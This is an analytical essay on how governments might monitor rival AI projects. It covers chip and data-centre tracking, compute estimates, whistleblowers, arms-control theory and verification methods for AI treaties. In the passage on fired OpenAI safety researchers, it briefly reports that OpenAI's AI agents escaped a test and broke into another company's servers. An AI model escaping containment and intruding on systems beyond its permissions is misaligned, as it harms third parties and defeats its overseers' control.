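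Private spending on AI has since risen sharply. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. That is close to $40 billion a year, half the cost of a Manhattan-sized programme. Levin and Maas had thought such a programme would be effectively beyond private companies. Outsiders can easily see this spending, but it may be a late signal. Levin and Maas allowed that the methods of 2020 might already have been good enough to reach AGI with much larger models, in which case the runway began years before the spending did.

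Governments can also be wrong about how close they are to their goals. From 1983 to 1993, the American military research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which pursued something like AGI with a very primitive idea of what that would require. A Soviet agent who read DARPA's plans would have learned what the Americans hoped to build, but might have wrongly concluded that they were about to build it.

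A single cheap discovery might let existing computers run AGI. This is the hardest case for an intelligence service, because there would be no building programme to detect beforehand, and even the people who made the discovery might have had little warning.

### Buildings, electricity and chips

A large data centre is hard to hide from a satellite. An analyst can estimate how much power it uses from its big halls, rows of cooling equipment and heavy connection to the electricity grid. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many developers relied on in 2023 and 2024, uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 70,000 of them. The accuracy of that estimate depends on knowing which chips are inside, which a photograph of the roof does not show.

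Power use doesn't show what the chips are doing either. A developer can use the same data hall to train a new model one month and to answer customers' questions the next. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that if a well-resourced state wanted to hide such uses, it would be difficult to distinguish them using outside measurements like power consumption. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic gives figures on how it divides its computing power between uses, arguing that the public needs more information than it can get from outside.

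A state could also avoid building one conspicuous site by spreading a single training run across many data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at this, and that each site might hold only about 5,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, such a site would use 7 megawatts, less than many ordinary data centres and factories use.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than trying to find secret data centres. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so a government that knows how many they produce and who buys them can roughly estimate the most chips any rival could own. Chips are also more closely tied to AI work than buildings are.

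Trade statistics already give a rough picture of where AI hardware goes. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. These figures could reassure an American official who feared that China was secretly far ahead in hardware.

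But such figures can miss chips that buyers want to hide. An earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart 2026) describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips. Outsiders were able to notice this flow using public data, but they cannot tell from customs records who ended up with the chips or whether the chips are now in one place or many.

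Better tracking of chips would need their owners' help. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately if governments let them in. Chips could also report their own location by measuring how long they take to exchange messages with servers around the world, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its position. Most of the methods in their survey still need years of development. They conclude that countries could probably verify many AI agreements, given strong political will and some participation from the countries under observation. This is much more hopeful than early writers were, but it mostly concerns states that have agreed to be checked, and spies would have to work without that cooperation.

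### What does the amount of hardware reveal?

Analysts have good reason to be careful about judging an AI project by its hardware. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had driven the recent growth in AI capabilities more than extra computing power had. He added that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used to train its Claude models. Most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, had required developers to report only training runs above that level.

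An H100 can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so 30,000 of them would take about 100 days to carry out 10²⁶ operations and would use roughly 42 megawatts. A one-gigawatt data centre could run more than twenty such projects at once, so outsiders who know that a rival owns one can infer little about how good its best model is.

In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, explains how the error arose. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained one family of Claude models with computing power worth about 50,000 H100s, but cut this to about 25,000 after the company's disclosure. To make the new figure fit what was known about Anthropic's profit margins, Nesov had to revise several assumptions together, including how precisely the chips stored numbers, how efficiently they ran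 and how much text the model had learned from. Under different assumptions, the outside evidence was consistent with both estimates.

An error like this can mislead a government in either direction. Suppose Ardenia learns from satellite pictures that Belmoria has a third as many chips and decides it is safely ahead. If Belmorian engineers have found methods that need only a quarter of the computing power, Belmoria can in effect do a third more than Ardenia. If Belmoria instead has the larger data centres but poorer methods, Ardenia will panic over a lead that does not exist, much as American analysts did over Soviet missile factories.

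Better data can make a similar difference, and satellite images don't reveal the quality of a developer's text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public methods and public collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better text reduced the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a developer using text and designs from 2025 needed about one forty-fourth of the computing power that a developer in 2019 did. The largest experiment used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, so the figures may not hold for leading models.

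The forum thread began with a worry about Plan A, a treaty proposal under which countries would publish their improvements to AI algorithms. Publishing them would be safe because monitors would watch every group of computers large enough to exploit them. The user backslashN feared that groups too small to monitor might soon be able to exploit them, if they could not already. Another commenter thought that secret projects would be easier than Plan A's designers had assumed, and that a pause in AI development therefore could not last as long.

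Nesov was less worried. Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models, and its strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov estimated that even with the latest methods, a developer would need about that many to match Claude Fable 5.0, one of the strongest. That takes tens of thousands of chips, which are much easier to find than a project small enough to fit in a garage. How long this remains true depends on how quickly the methods improve.

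Hardware also matters for research, because developers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Kaplan still describes computing power as perhaps the most important resource in AI research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple formula in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing power to the power 0.45. Under this formula, doubling the chips available for experiments would speed up progress by about 37 per cent with no extra researchers. An outsider who sees a project's computing power growing quickly therefore has some evidence that its methods will improve too, but only if the new chips are used for research rather than for serving customers.

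### Could a state hide its research?

Ideas are easier to hide than finished models. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examines how governments could verify an agreement banning some kinds of AI research. He cites an investigation of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the methods were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight of these chips fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no way to find every group of computers that small.

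Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, however, and some of the most valuable prove useful only at scale. A developer who wants to use them in a leading model has to test them on more chips, which makes the work easier to detect. A state could therefore collect promising methods in secret for years and become visible only when it started testing them together. If the final training run took 100 days, as in the calculation above, rivals might have no more warning than that. A rival whose intelligence service took two months to notice and confirm the run would have about six weeks left to respond.

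Scher proposes looking for people as well as machines. He estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have skills relevant to leading AI research, or only thousands by a narrow count. Intelligence agencies could watch the most likely candidates, intercept communications and follow payments for staff or rented chips. They could also search for unsuspected organisations, as they have for secret weapons programmes. But Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than those programmes because it needs so few chips.

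Tracking researchers will become less useful as AI systems take over research. A state that wants a thousand more researchers has to recruit them, which somebody may notice, but it can copy an AI system without anyone leaving a job. Scher observes that monitoring AI systems would at least raise fewer objections than monitoring people. This helps inspectors who have permission to enter the data centre, but it doesn't help spies outside who are trying to learn what the AI systems are doing.

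### Money, staff and silence

An organisation's finances and hiring reveal how seriously it is pursuing AI. Publicly traded companies have to publish accounts, and their job advertisements show which skills they lack. Less information is available about government projects, whose spending can be hidden in military budgets. Levin and Maas also expected that a state might secretly fund private companies, in which case an analyst could mistake part of a national programme for ordinary business.

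Large budgets do not guarantee results and may have harmless explanations. A company that hires 200 safety researchers might be preparing to slow down, or it might need them because it is about to release something dangerous. To tell which, analysts would have to know what the researchers are working on.

Outsiders can learn about a secret project by noticing what scientists have stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission. He guessed correctly that scientists there were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

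The same reasoning works less well for AI. Companies keep quiet about their methods to protect their profits, so a sudden silence does not necessarily mean that a government has taken over. Where research is still open, a state might keep publishing its less important work to avoid a noticeable silence. Scher suggests that inspectors collect and study published AI research anyway, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear science. He expects this to catch people who break the rules openly, for instance because they object to them on principle.

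### What released models show

Anyone with access to a rival's AI system can test it. This gives AI analysts an advantage over their Cold War predecessors, because the Soviet Union did not sell its missiles to Americans. Many Chinese developers publish their model weights, so American analysts can examine the models on their own computers for as long as they like. The most advanced American companies keep their weights private, but Chinese analysts can still learn what the models do by using them.

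Outsiders can detect a change in an AI project's pace from public test scores, without spying. In a late 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist examined scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. On this index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025.

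The reason for Anthropic's acceleration is disputed. Many people attribute it to AI systems helping to develop their successors, which could be the beginning of an intelligence explosion. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was late to benefit from a training method that had already helped OpenAI. A foreign government that accepted the first explanation might feel it had to act at once, while the second would give it much less cause for alarm. Better access does not necessarily settle the question. Much of the internal evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative.

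Outsiders who judge a company by its released models will also underestimate it. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 pointed out in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan's charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model at the time. Outsiders could only guess at this gap until December, when Anthropic chose to disclose it, which a government project probably would not do.

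Analysts can also learn something about safety by testing a released model, such as whether it helps with a request for a dangerous weapon. But the developer may remove the public model's safeguards for internal use, and analysts cannot tell from the model's good behaviour how long the developer spent checking it.

### Intercepts and agents

Outsiders can see unreleased work only through access to a project's communications or its people. An agency that could read internal messages might learn test results long before a release. It might also find managers arguing over whether to shorten the safety checks, which would be far better evidence of corner-cutting than any photograph. Encryption makes these messages difficult to read.

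Even a genuine internal figure can be easy to misread. Developers often measure pretraining loss, which indicates how well a model predicts text before they train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. A lower loss is better. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index:

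| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

Of the four models, o3 was the most capable because OpenAI had improved it greatly in later training, but a spy who stole only the losses would have ranked GPT-4.5 first and found the other three almost identical. The spy also could not have compared these losses directly with Anthropic's, because each company measures loss on its own data. An agency would need people who knew which numbers mattered and what each project meant by them.

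Human agents can explain this kind of context and report plans that nobody has written down. They are also the people most able to deceive. Scher cites the British government's 2004 review of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction when discussing the search for secret programmes. The review examined successes as well as the failure over Iraq, and it found serious doubts about several important human sources in that case. Iraq did not have the stockpiles that Western governments expected, and the intelligence helped to justify a war.

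Under an agreement, inspectors could interview researchers openly. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at sites they visit. Scher also suggests searching offices and computers, because researchers benefit from keeping records of their experiments. He is more cautious about polygraphs. American intelligence agencies use them on their own employees, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Scher thinks a weak result might still help investigators decide where to look next.

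### Leaks and former staff

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among eight ways to discover or prevent secret projects, ahead of every kind of spying. Scher and Thiergart also judge that whistleblower programmes and interviews would probably be effective and could check claims about models, working practices and chip production. These judgements are informal. One reason to doubt them is that the West waited a long time for a defector from the Soviet biological weapons programme, while an AI project might be over in two years.

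Employees who leak choose the timing, and they usually speak out after a quarrel, a frightening discovery or a call from a journalist, not because a foreign government has an important decision to make. A leak also usually reveals only part of a plan, whereas in Matsui's model it reveals the whole plan. An employee may know about one team's tests but nothing about the negotiations between the company's leaders and the government.

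Leaks also tend to contain bad news. An engineer who thinks managers have ignored a serious fault may feel obliged to tell a newspaper, but one who thinks the safety tests are adequate has little reason to risk a career by doing so. The Air Force's leaks during the missile gap were one-sided in the same way. A government that relied on leaks from a rival's AI project could end up believing the project was more reckless than it was, and respond by cutting corners itself.

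Outsiders find it hard to check what they hear about an AI project. Leakers risk exposure if they provide documents, but without them people have to take the story on trust. The company can deny the story but may be unable to disprove it without revealing secrets. Its leaders may also have arranged the disclosure to impress investors or frighten a competitor, and a foreign analyst may not be able to tell this from a real leak.

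Former employees can speak with less immediate risk than current ones, and knowing their names makes them easier to assess. But their knowledge goes out of date quickly in a field where three new internal models can appear in four months. Many also go to work for competitors, where they may reassure their new employer about how far its rival has got, but may also bring useful methods with them.

Companies have ways to keep former staff quiet. Until 2024 OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, threatening that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The company abandoned the practice after journalists exposed it.

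### What protects people who speak?

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say exactly what the three had done.

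The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, though talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR after a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

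Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have believed they were doing their jobs, and OpenAI may have believed they had shared more than its rules allowed. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the investigation's findings. At least some of the communication Korbak described was with an evaluator the company had invited, so this was not a typical leak. The case shows that even people with official permission to talk to outsiders can lose their jobs in a dispute over how they did it.

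The three feared that how OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety. If they are right, outsiders will lose some of their best sources, whatever the company intended.

Scher suggests that people who report secret projects should have secure and anonymous ways to make contact, and that governments should forbid retaliation against them. They might also receive money. The American financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher proposes asylum for people in more dangerous positions and their families. World leaders could also announce that working on a forbidden project is a serious offence even if a superior orders it.

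Most of these protections depend on an agreement that makes the project illegal. In an open race between two governments, the project that a whistleblower wants to expose may be official policy. An American engineer can complain to Congress about corner-cutting at home, but passing the same details to Chinese officials could be espionage. A Chinese engineer who contacted the Americans would risk a long prison sentence or worse. An insider who wanted to reassure or warn a rival government legally would usually have to get the information published first, or give it to an international body that both governments had agreed to trust.

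Whistleblower protection also affects what a government can infer from silence. Levin and Maas treated the absence of rumours as evidence that no secret crash programme existed, but this works only if insiders would probably have talked. Suppose Ardenia thinks Belmoria's project is equally likely to be careful or reckless, and that only a reckless project would produce a whistleblower. If insiders feel safe enough that a reckless project has an 80 per cent chance of producing one within a year, a year of silence lowers the probability of recklessness from 50 to about 17 per cent. If they are so afraid that the chance is only 10 per cent, the same silence lowers it only to about 47 per cent.

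## Can monitoring prove restraint without giving away the technology?

The insiders who know best whether an AI project is being careful usually also know how its systems work. If one of them reports to a rival government, the same messages can both reassure that government and help it catch up. Soviet spies in the wartime American bomb programme sent Moscow both kinds of information.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with a British team in 1944, told his Soviet contact that the Americans were about to test a bomb, and later how much uranium and plutonium their plants were producing. Soviet officials could use those figures to estimate how many bombs the United States might have. But Fuchs also handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and Theodore Hall, another physicist there, separately passed on information about its design. The first Soviet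 bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

Moscow could have used the production figures without the design. If the American government had wanted to reassure Stalin about the size of its arsenal, it could have published the figures and kept the design secret. It could not control which of the two Fuchs passed to Moscow, because it did not know he was a spy.

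Invited inspectors create a similar problem, known as the transparency-security trade-off. Information that proves a state is keeping an agreement can also help its rival attack it or catch up.

### When is a deal possible?

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a theory around this trade-off. They ask why rivals rarely reach arms agreements, given that arms races are expensive and both sides should prefer a deal that leaves them equally strong for less money. They argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is not enough, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in.

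Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. If Belmoria might arm and Ardenia is watching, each round goes like this:

1. Ardenia either acts against Belmoria, by war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers terms for settling their disputes.
2. Belmoria decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If Belmoria accepts, it can still try to arm in secret. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and everyone notices a success at once.
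4. If the attempt fails, Ardenia detects it with probability τ. This probability is lower if Belmoria is closed, because Ardenia then has only its own spies, intercepts and satellites.

Opening up also has a cost for Belmoria. Inspectors may learn things that would help Ardenia in a war or an arms race.

A deal without inspections is possible if Belmoria expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain:

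δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here S is what the two states save by avoiding conflict, and Ardenia can offer Belmoria up to that amount for keeping the deal. W is what a conflict would be worth to Belmoria once it had armed, V is what Belmoria gets if the deal collapses, and δ is slightly less than 1 because the states value the future a little less than the present.

Suppose the issues in dispute are worth 100. A conflict would leave Ardenia with 60 and Belmoria with 30, and destroy the other 10. New arms would raise Belmoria's 30 to 57. Each attempt to build them costs 0.4 and has a 20 per cent chance of success, so an attempt is worth about 5 to Belmoria. The reward for honesty is at most 10, so Belmoria will keep the deal only if cheating carries at least a 50 per cent chance of losing that reward. Ardenia will notice any successful attempt, which accounts for 20 of the 50 percentage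 points. To make up the other 30, Ardenia has to detect three-eighths of the failed attempts.

If Ardenia's intelligence services can do that on their own, the two states can make a deal without inspections. If not, a deal requires Belmoria to admit inspectors. Belmoria could then expel them and try to arm, which would be worth about 35 to it, so the deal must give it at least that much. That leaves at most 65 for Ardenia. If the inspectors' discoveries would make a conflict worth more than 65 to Ardenia, it would do better to attack than to keep the deal. Belmoria can foresee this, so it will not let the inspectors in.

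Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. But they assume that a state can make only modest progress before its rival can respond. If new arms raised Belmoria's 30 to 90 instead of 57, a single attempt would be worth more than the whole reward, and even certain detection would not deter it. An AI breakthrough that gave its owner a decisive advantage within weeks could have the same effect.

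The theory gives some support to the idea that spying can be stabilizing, because good intelligence makes a deal possible without the risks of inspection. However, the model treats the harm that spies do as fixed. It assumes that better spying only helps Ardenia catch cheating, while better inspections can also give it an advantage in a conflict. Real spying can also transfer technology, as Fuchs's reports did when they helped the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb.

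### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three historical periods that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. They used policymakers' statements and writings, rather than numerical coding, to judge whether leaders thought they could detect cheating on their own and how dangerous they thought inspections would be.

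After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. It had good reason to, because the United States was also trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but a visit could also reveal how his guards protected him. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security.

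In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials assumed that he was hiding weapons. A few intelligence analysts suggested that he might also be protecting himself, but the official view did not change, and the United States invaded in 2003. A government watching a secretive AI project could make the same mistake, because a project that fears theft and one that is breaking an agreement both have reason to turn inspectors away.

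Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, so governments could rely on spies and newspapers to notice one. The British Admiralty thought inspections of ship numbers were unnecessary. Aircraft were harder to monitor, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked, as they had in Germany after 1918, but Britain did not want them to see how few military supplies it had. Its navy minister called this "the bareness of the cupboard". If France had found out, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

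The naval treaties are the clearest case in which ordinary espionage was enough to support an arms agreement. They also show that such an agreement leaves out the weapons spies cannot count, since the powers kept competing in those.

American officials recognised the trade-off early in the Cold War. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman quote a 1951 CIA estimate of which side would learn more from inspections. The CIA expected the United States to gain more general knowledge, because Soviet society was so closed, but thought detailed inspection of atomic research would greatly benefit the Soviet Union. American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, because they were confident Moscow would refuse and take the blame.

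A plan to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, when the United States still thought it would need inspectors. The 1972 agreement succeeded because satellites could count launchers. The superpowers did not accept inspections on their own territory until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, after both had decided that limited inspections would reveal little of importance.

This last case is the least convincing as a test of the theory. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 and wanted to cut military spending. Soviet political leaders then concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide disorganisation. Believing that inspections were safe may have led them to want a treaty, or they may have come to believe it because they already wanted one. It is hard to tell which from documents about what officials thought, and few internal Soviet records from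 the earlier decades are available for comparison. The interwar case is stronger, because the same governments at the same conferences agreed to limit one kind of weapon and not the others.

### Where does AI fit?

New technology can make monitoring more accurate without making agreements easier. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) suggests asking how much a new monitoring tool improves what a state can see without the other side's help, whether the watched state can show that the tool collects only certain information, and whether the tool makes hiding easier or harder.

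Human spies are good at checking whether a rival is showing restraint, but bad at keeping its technology secret. An agent inside an AI laboratory may see a great deal, and the laboratory can't control what the agent copies. Spies also tend to encourage concealment, because a laboratory that discovers one will restrict what its staff can see. A satellite reveals less, but governments can tolerate it more easily because everyone knows roughly what a photograph from space can show.

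The difficulty also depends on what the monitors are watching. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies two ideas from Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's work on technologies with both military and civilian uses. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military use from the civilian one. Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology, and therefore how many unrelated secrets an inspector might come across. Some familiar technologies fit the scheme like this:

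| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles in silos | Warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Uranium enrichment | Biotechnology |

Countries have reached agreements on the technologies in the first three boxes. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to check. But nuclear plants are fairly isolated from the rest of a country's military and industry, and many governments have accepted inspectors there. Biotechnology is harder to monitor, because vaccine and weapons plants look alike and inspectors might also learn valuable trade secrets. This helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspections.

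During the Cold War, space weapons became hard to monitor without exposing sensitive information. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and by the 1980s satellites served so many military and commercial purposes that inspecting them would have revealed a great deal. Several rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed.

AI as a whole belongs in the same category as biotechnology. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help repair or attack it, and governments and companies are putting AI into almost everything they do. If an agreement banned only military AI, inspectors would have to examine systems closely to find out what they were for, and would learn many other secrets in the process.

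An agreement could avoid part of this problem by limiting every large training run, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then have to measure computing power but would not need to separate military from civilian work. Daley considers this easier than monitoring biotechnology, since large computing clusters are hard to hide. Inspections could still expose sensitive information, because one cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes. An inspector who checks how its chips are connected and how busy they are could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are, which could help an enemy plan sabotage.

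### Which facts reassure, and which help a rival catch up?

Some facts about an AI project could calm a rival without giving it much technical help, while others would be of more use to its engineers than to its diplomats:

| Fact about the project | Value as reassurance | Help to a rival's engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Training has stopped | High | Very little |
| Amount of computing power in a training run | High if it is less than the rival feared | Little |
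| Results of safety tests | High if the rival trusts the tests | Some, if they reveal how the system works |
| Speed at which methods are improving | High if progress is slow | Some, because it shows what is possible |
| Algorithms and training data | Low by themselves | High |
| Model weights | Useful for testing the system | Complete, since they are the system |

Capability and safety are the hardest things to verify without giving away the technology. Computing power is a poor guide to capability when methods are improving quickly, so a rival that learns only the size of a training run will also want to know how efficient the methods are, and a good answer may reveal them. A government might doubt a rival's safety test results unless its own experts could examine the model, but experts who can ask the model enough questions can use the answers to train another model to copy some of its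 abilities.

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 shows how large this overlap can be. METR tried to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A rival government would badly want to know this, because it bears on whether an intelligence explosion has begun. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal data but kept the right to remove confidential information from the published report.

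METR could publish its main conclusions. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether the redactions mattered to its findings. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it.

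Anthropic may have been cautious for ordinary commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot judge whether each cut was necessary. Still, the case is good evidence that the overlap is real. The best evidence was too sensitive to publish, even though the question was about speed, not technique, and the evaluators had no interest in copying the technology.

The case also shows how a third party can help. Coe and Vaynman suggest that two rivals could give an outside monitor full access if it told them only whether each was complying. METR did something similar for the public by studying the secret evidence and publishing a verdict. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed with Anthropic in finding it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early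 warning threshold.

A foreign government would have more reason than the public to doubt such a verdict. METR is an American organisation that Anthropic invited in, and Chinese officials could not check the missing evidence. An international monitor with staff from both countries would be easier to trust but also easier to infiltrate, as the American agents in the Iraq inspections showed. Even if a rival trusted this verdict, it might well decide to hurry after learning that an American company's progress had doubled in speed for reasons the rival could not see.

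### Inspections that answer only yes or no

The INF negotiators found a way to learn one fact about a missile without learning much else. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which was made in the same factory. The missiles had matching first stages but different second stages, and both left the factory in closed canisters. Opening every canister would have shown American inspectors far more about the SS-25 than the Soviet Union was willing to reveal.

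American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, but became less keen when they realised that Soviet inspectors could then visit sensitive American factories. Officials nicknamed it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because Soviet inspectors could even have demanded to see a breakfast cereal plant. American engineers instead developed CargoScan, an X-ray sensor at the factory exit that measured enough of a missile's second stage to identify the missile. According to Coe and Vaynman, both sides understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought the arrangement would catch enough of them.

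Even this narrow measurement caused arguments. Soviet officials later complained that CargoScan's images covered several centimetres more of the missile than the two sides had agreed.

In the late 1990s, American, Russian and international experts worked on a stricter version for nuclear warheads. A detector would measure the radiation from a sealed container, and an electronic barrier would hide the measurements and show inspectors only a green or red light. Both sides have to trust the device, but the host may suspect that it is secretly recording, and the inspectors may suspect that the host has rigged it to show green. No treaty has yet used such a device to check warheads.

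An equivalent for AI would show, for example, whether a group of chips had carried out an undeclared training run above an agreed size. Daley imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare all runs above that size in advance. Data centres would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving traces, and a joint technical body would compare these with lists of chips. More advanced chips could use cryptography to prove how much work they had done without revealing the model or the training method. The inspectors would learn the size of the run, which is near the top of the table above, but none of the information at the bottom.

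In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI development on large numbers of specialised chips could be made no worse than those that nuclear arms control had overcome. Engineers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check hardware without revealing its owner's secrets. Governments would have to set up an incomplete system early, so that they could quickly fill the gaps if they later wanted a treaty.

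*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also describes methods that protect confidential information as promising, but it found only a handful of research papers between 2023 and 2025 specifically on verifying the most advanced AI. Daley mentions more recent research that measured and reduced unnecessary disclosure in six limited verification tasks. Nobody has shown that a complete system would withstand a determined government, and Daley describes the claim that it could as conjecture.

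Nuclear testing offers a rough guide to how long the work might take. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and trying out ideas later used in the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A verification system for AI would have to be ready much sooner to be useful, but experts from different countries could start testing equipment before their governments agree on anything.

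### Can a yes-or-no answer still reveal too much?

A long series of answers can give away more than a single answer, which gives away little. If a data centre reports every day whether it is training a large model, a rival will soon know how long each training run lasts and how often the laboratory starts a new one. The rival can compare this with power use, job advertisements and published research. Daley points out that the rival can also store the answers and study them later with better AI, so the government that supplies them has to guess what future systems will be able to infer.

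A government that fears such inferences might share less information. Its rival would then be less certain that the government is complying and would ask for more access, which would make the government more worried about spying. Better AI tools could speed up this cycle, because they make monitoring more accurate and make it easier to extract secrets from the results.

Technical improvements cannot settle how much uncertainty the two governments should accept, either. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Earthquake sensors could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgements about risk, not the results of a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. An AI agreement could fail in the same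 way if its opponents treated every imaginable form of cheating as proof that nobody could verify it.

The side that is ahead may not want to reassure anyone. Daley's proposal assumes that neither country expects a small lead to become permanent, so that both would benefit from early warning of what the other is doing. A government that expects to win outright has less reason to agree, because warning would give its rival time to respond.

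### Can a project be both secure and open?

Some people see strong security as an alternative to cooperation. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the United States might not need an international agreement if export controls on chips and very good protection of model weights preserved its lead. These measures would address the danger of theft but would not reassure China, whose leaders would have to guess how far ahead the Americans were.

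If good security stops rivals from monitoring an AI project, deliberate openness could let them see its restraint. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, uses the term "demonstrative verification" for a state proving its restraint without a treaty, by making its behaviour easy to observe with widely available tools. An AI project could announce a pause and let outsiders measure the falling power use at its largest data centres. This evidence would be incomplete, since the project might have moved its work elsewhere, but it would be stronger if the country had also accounted for most of its chips.

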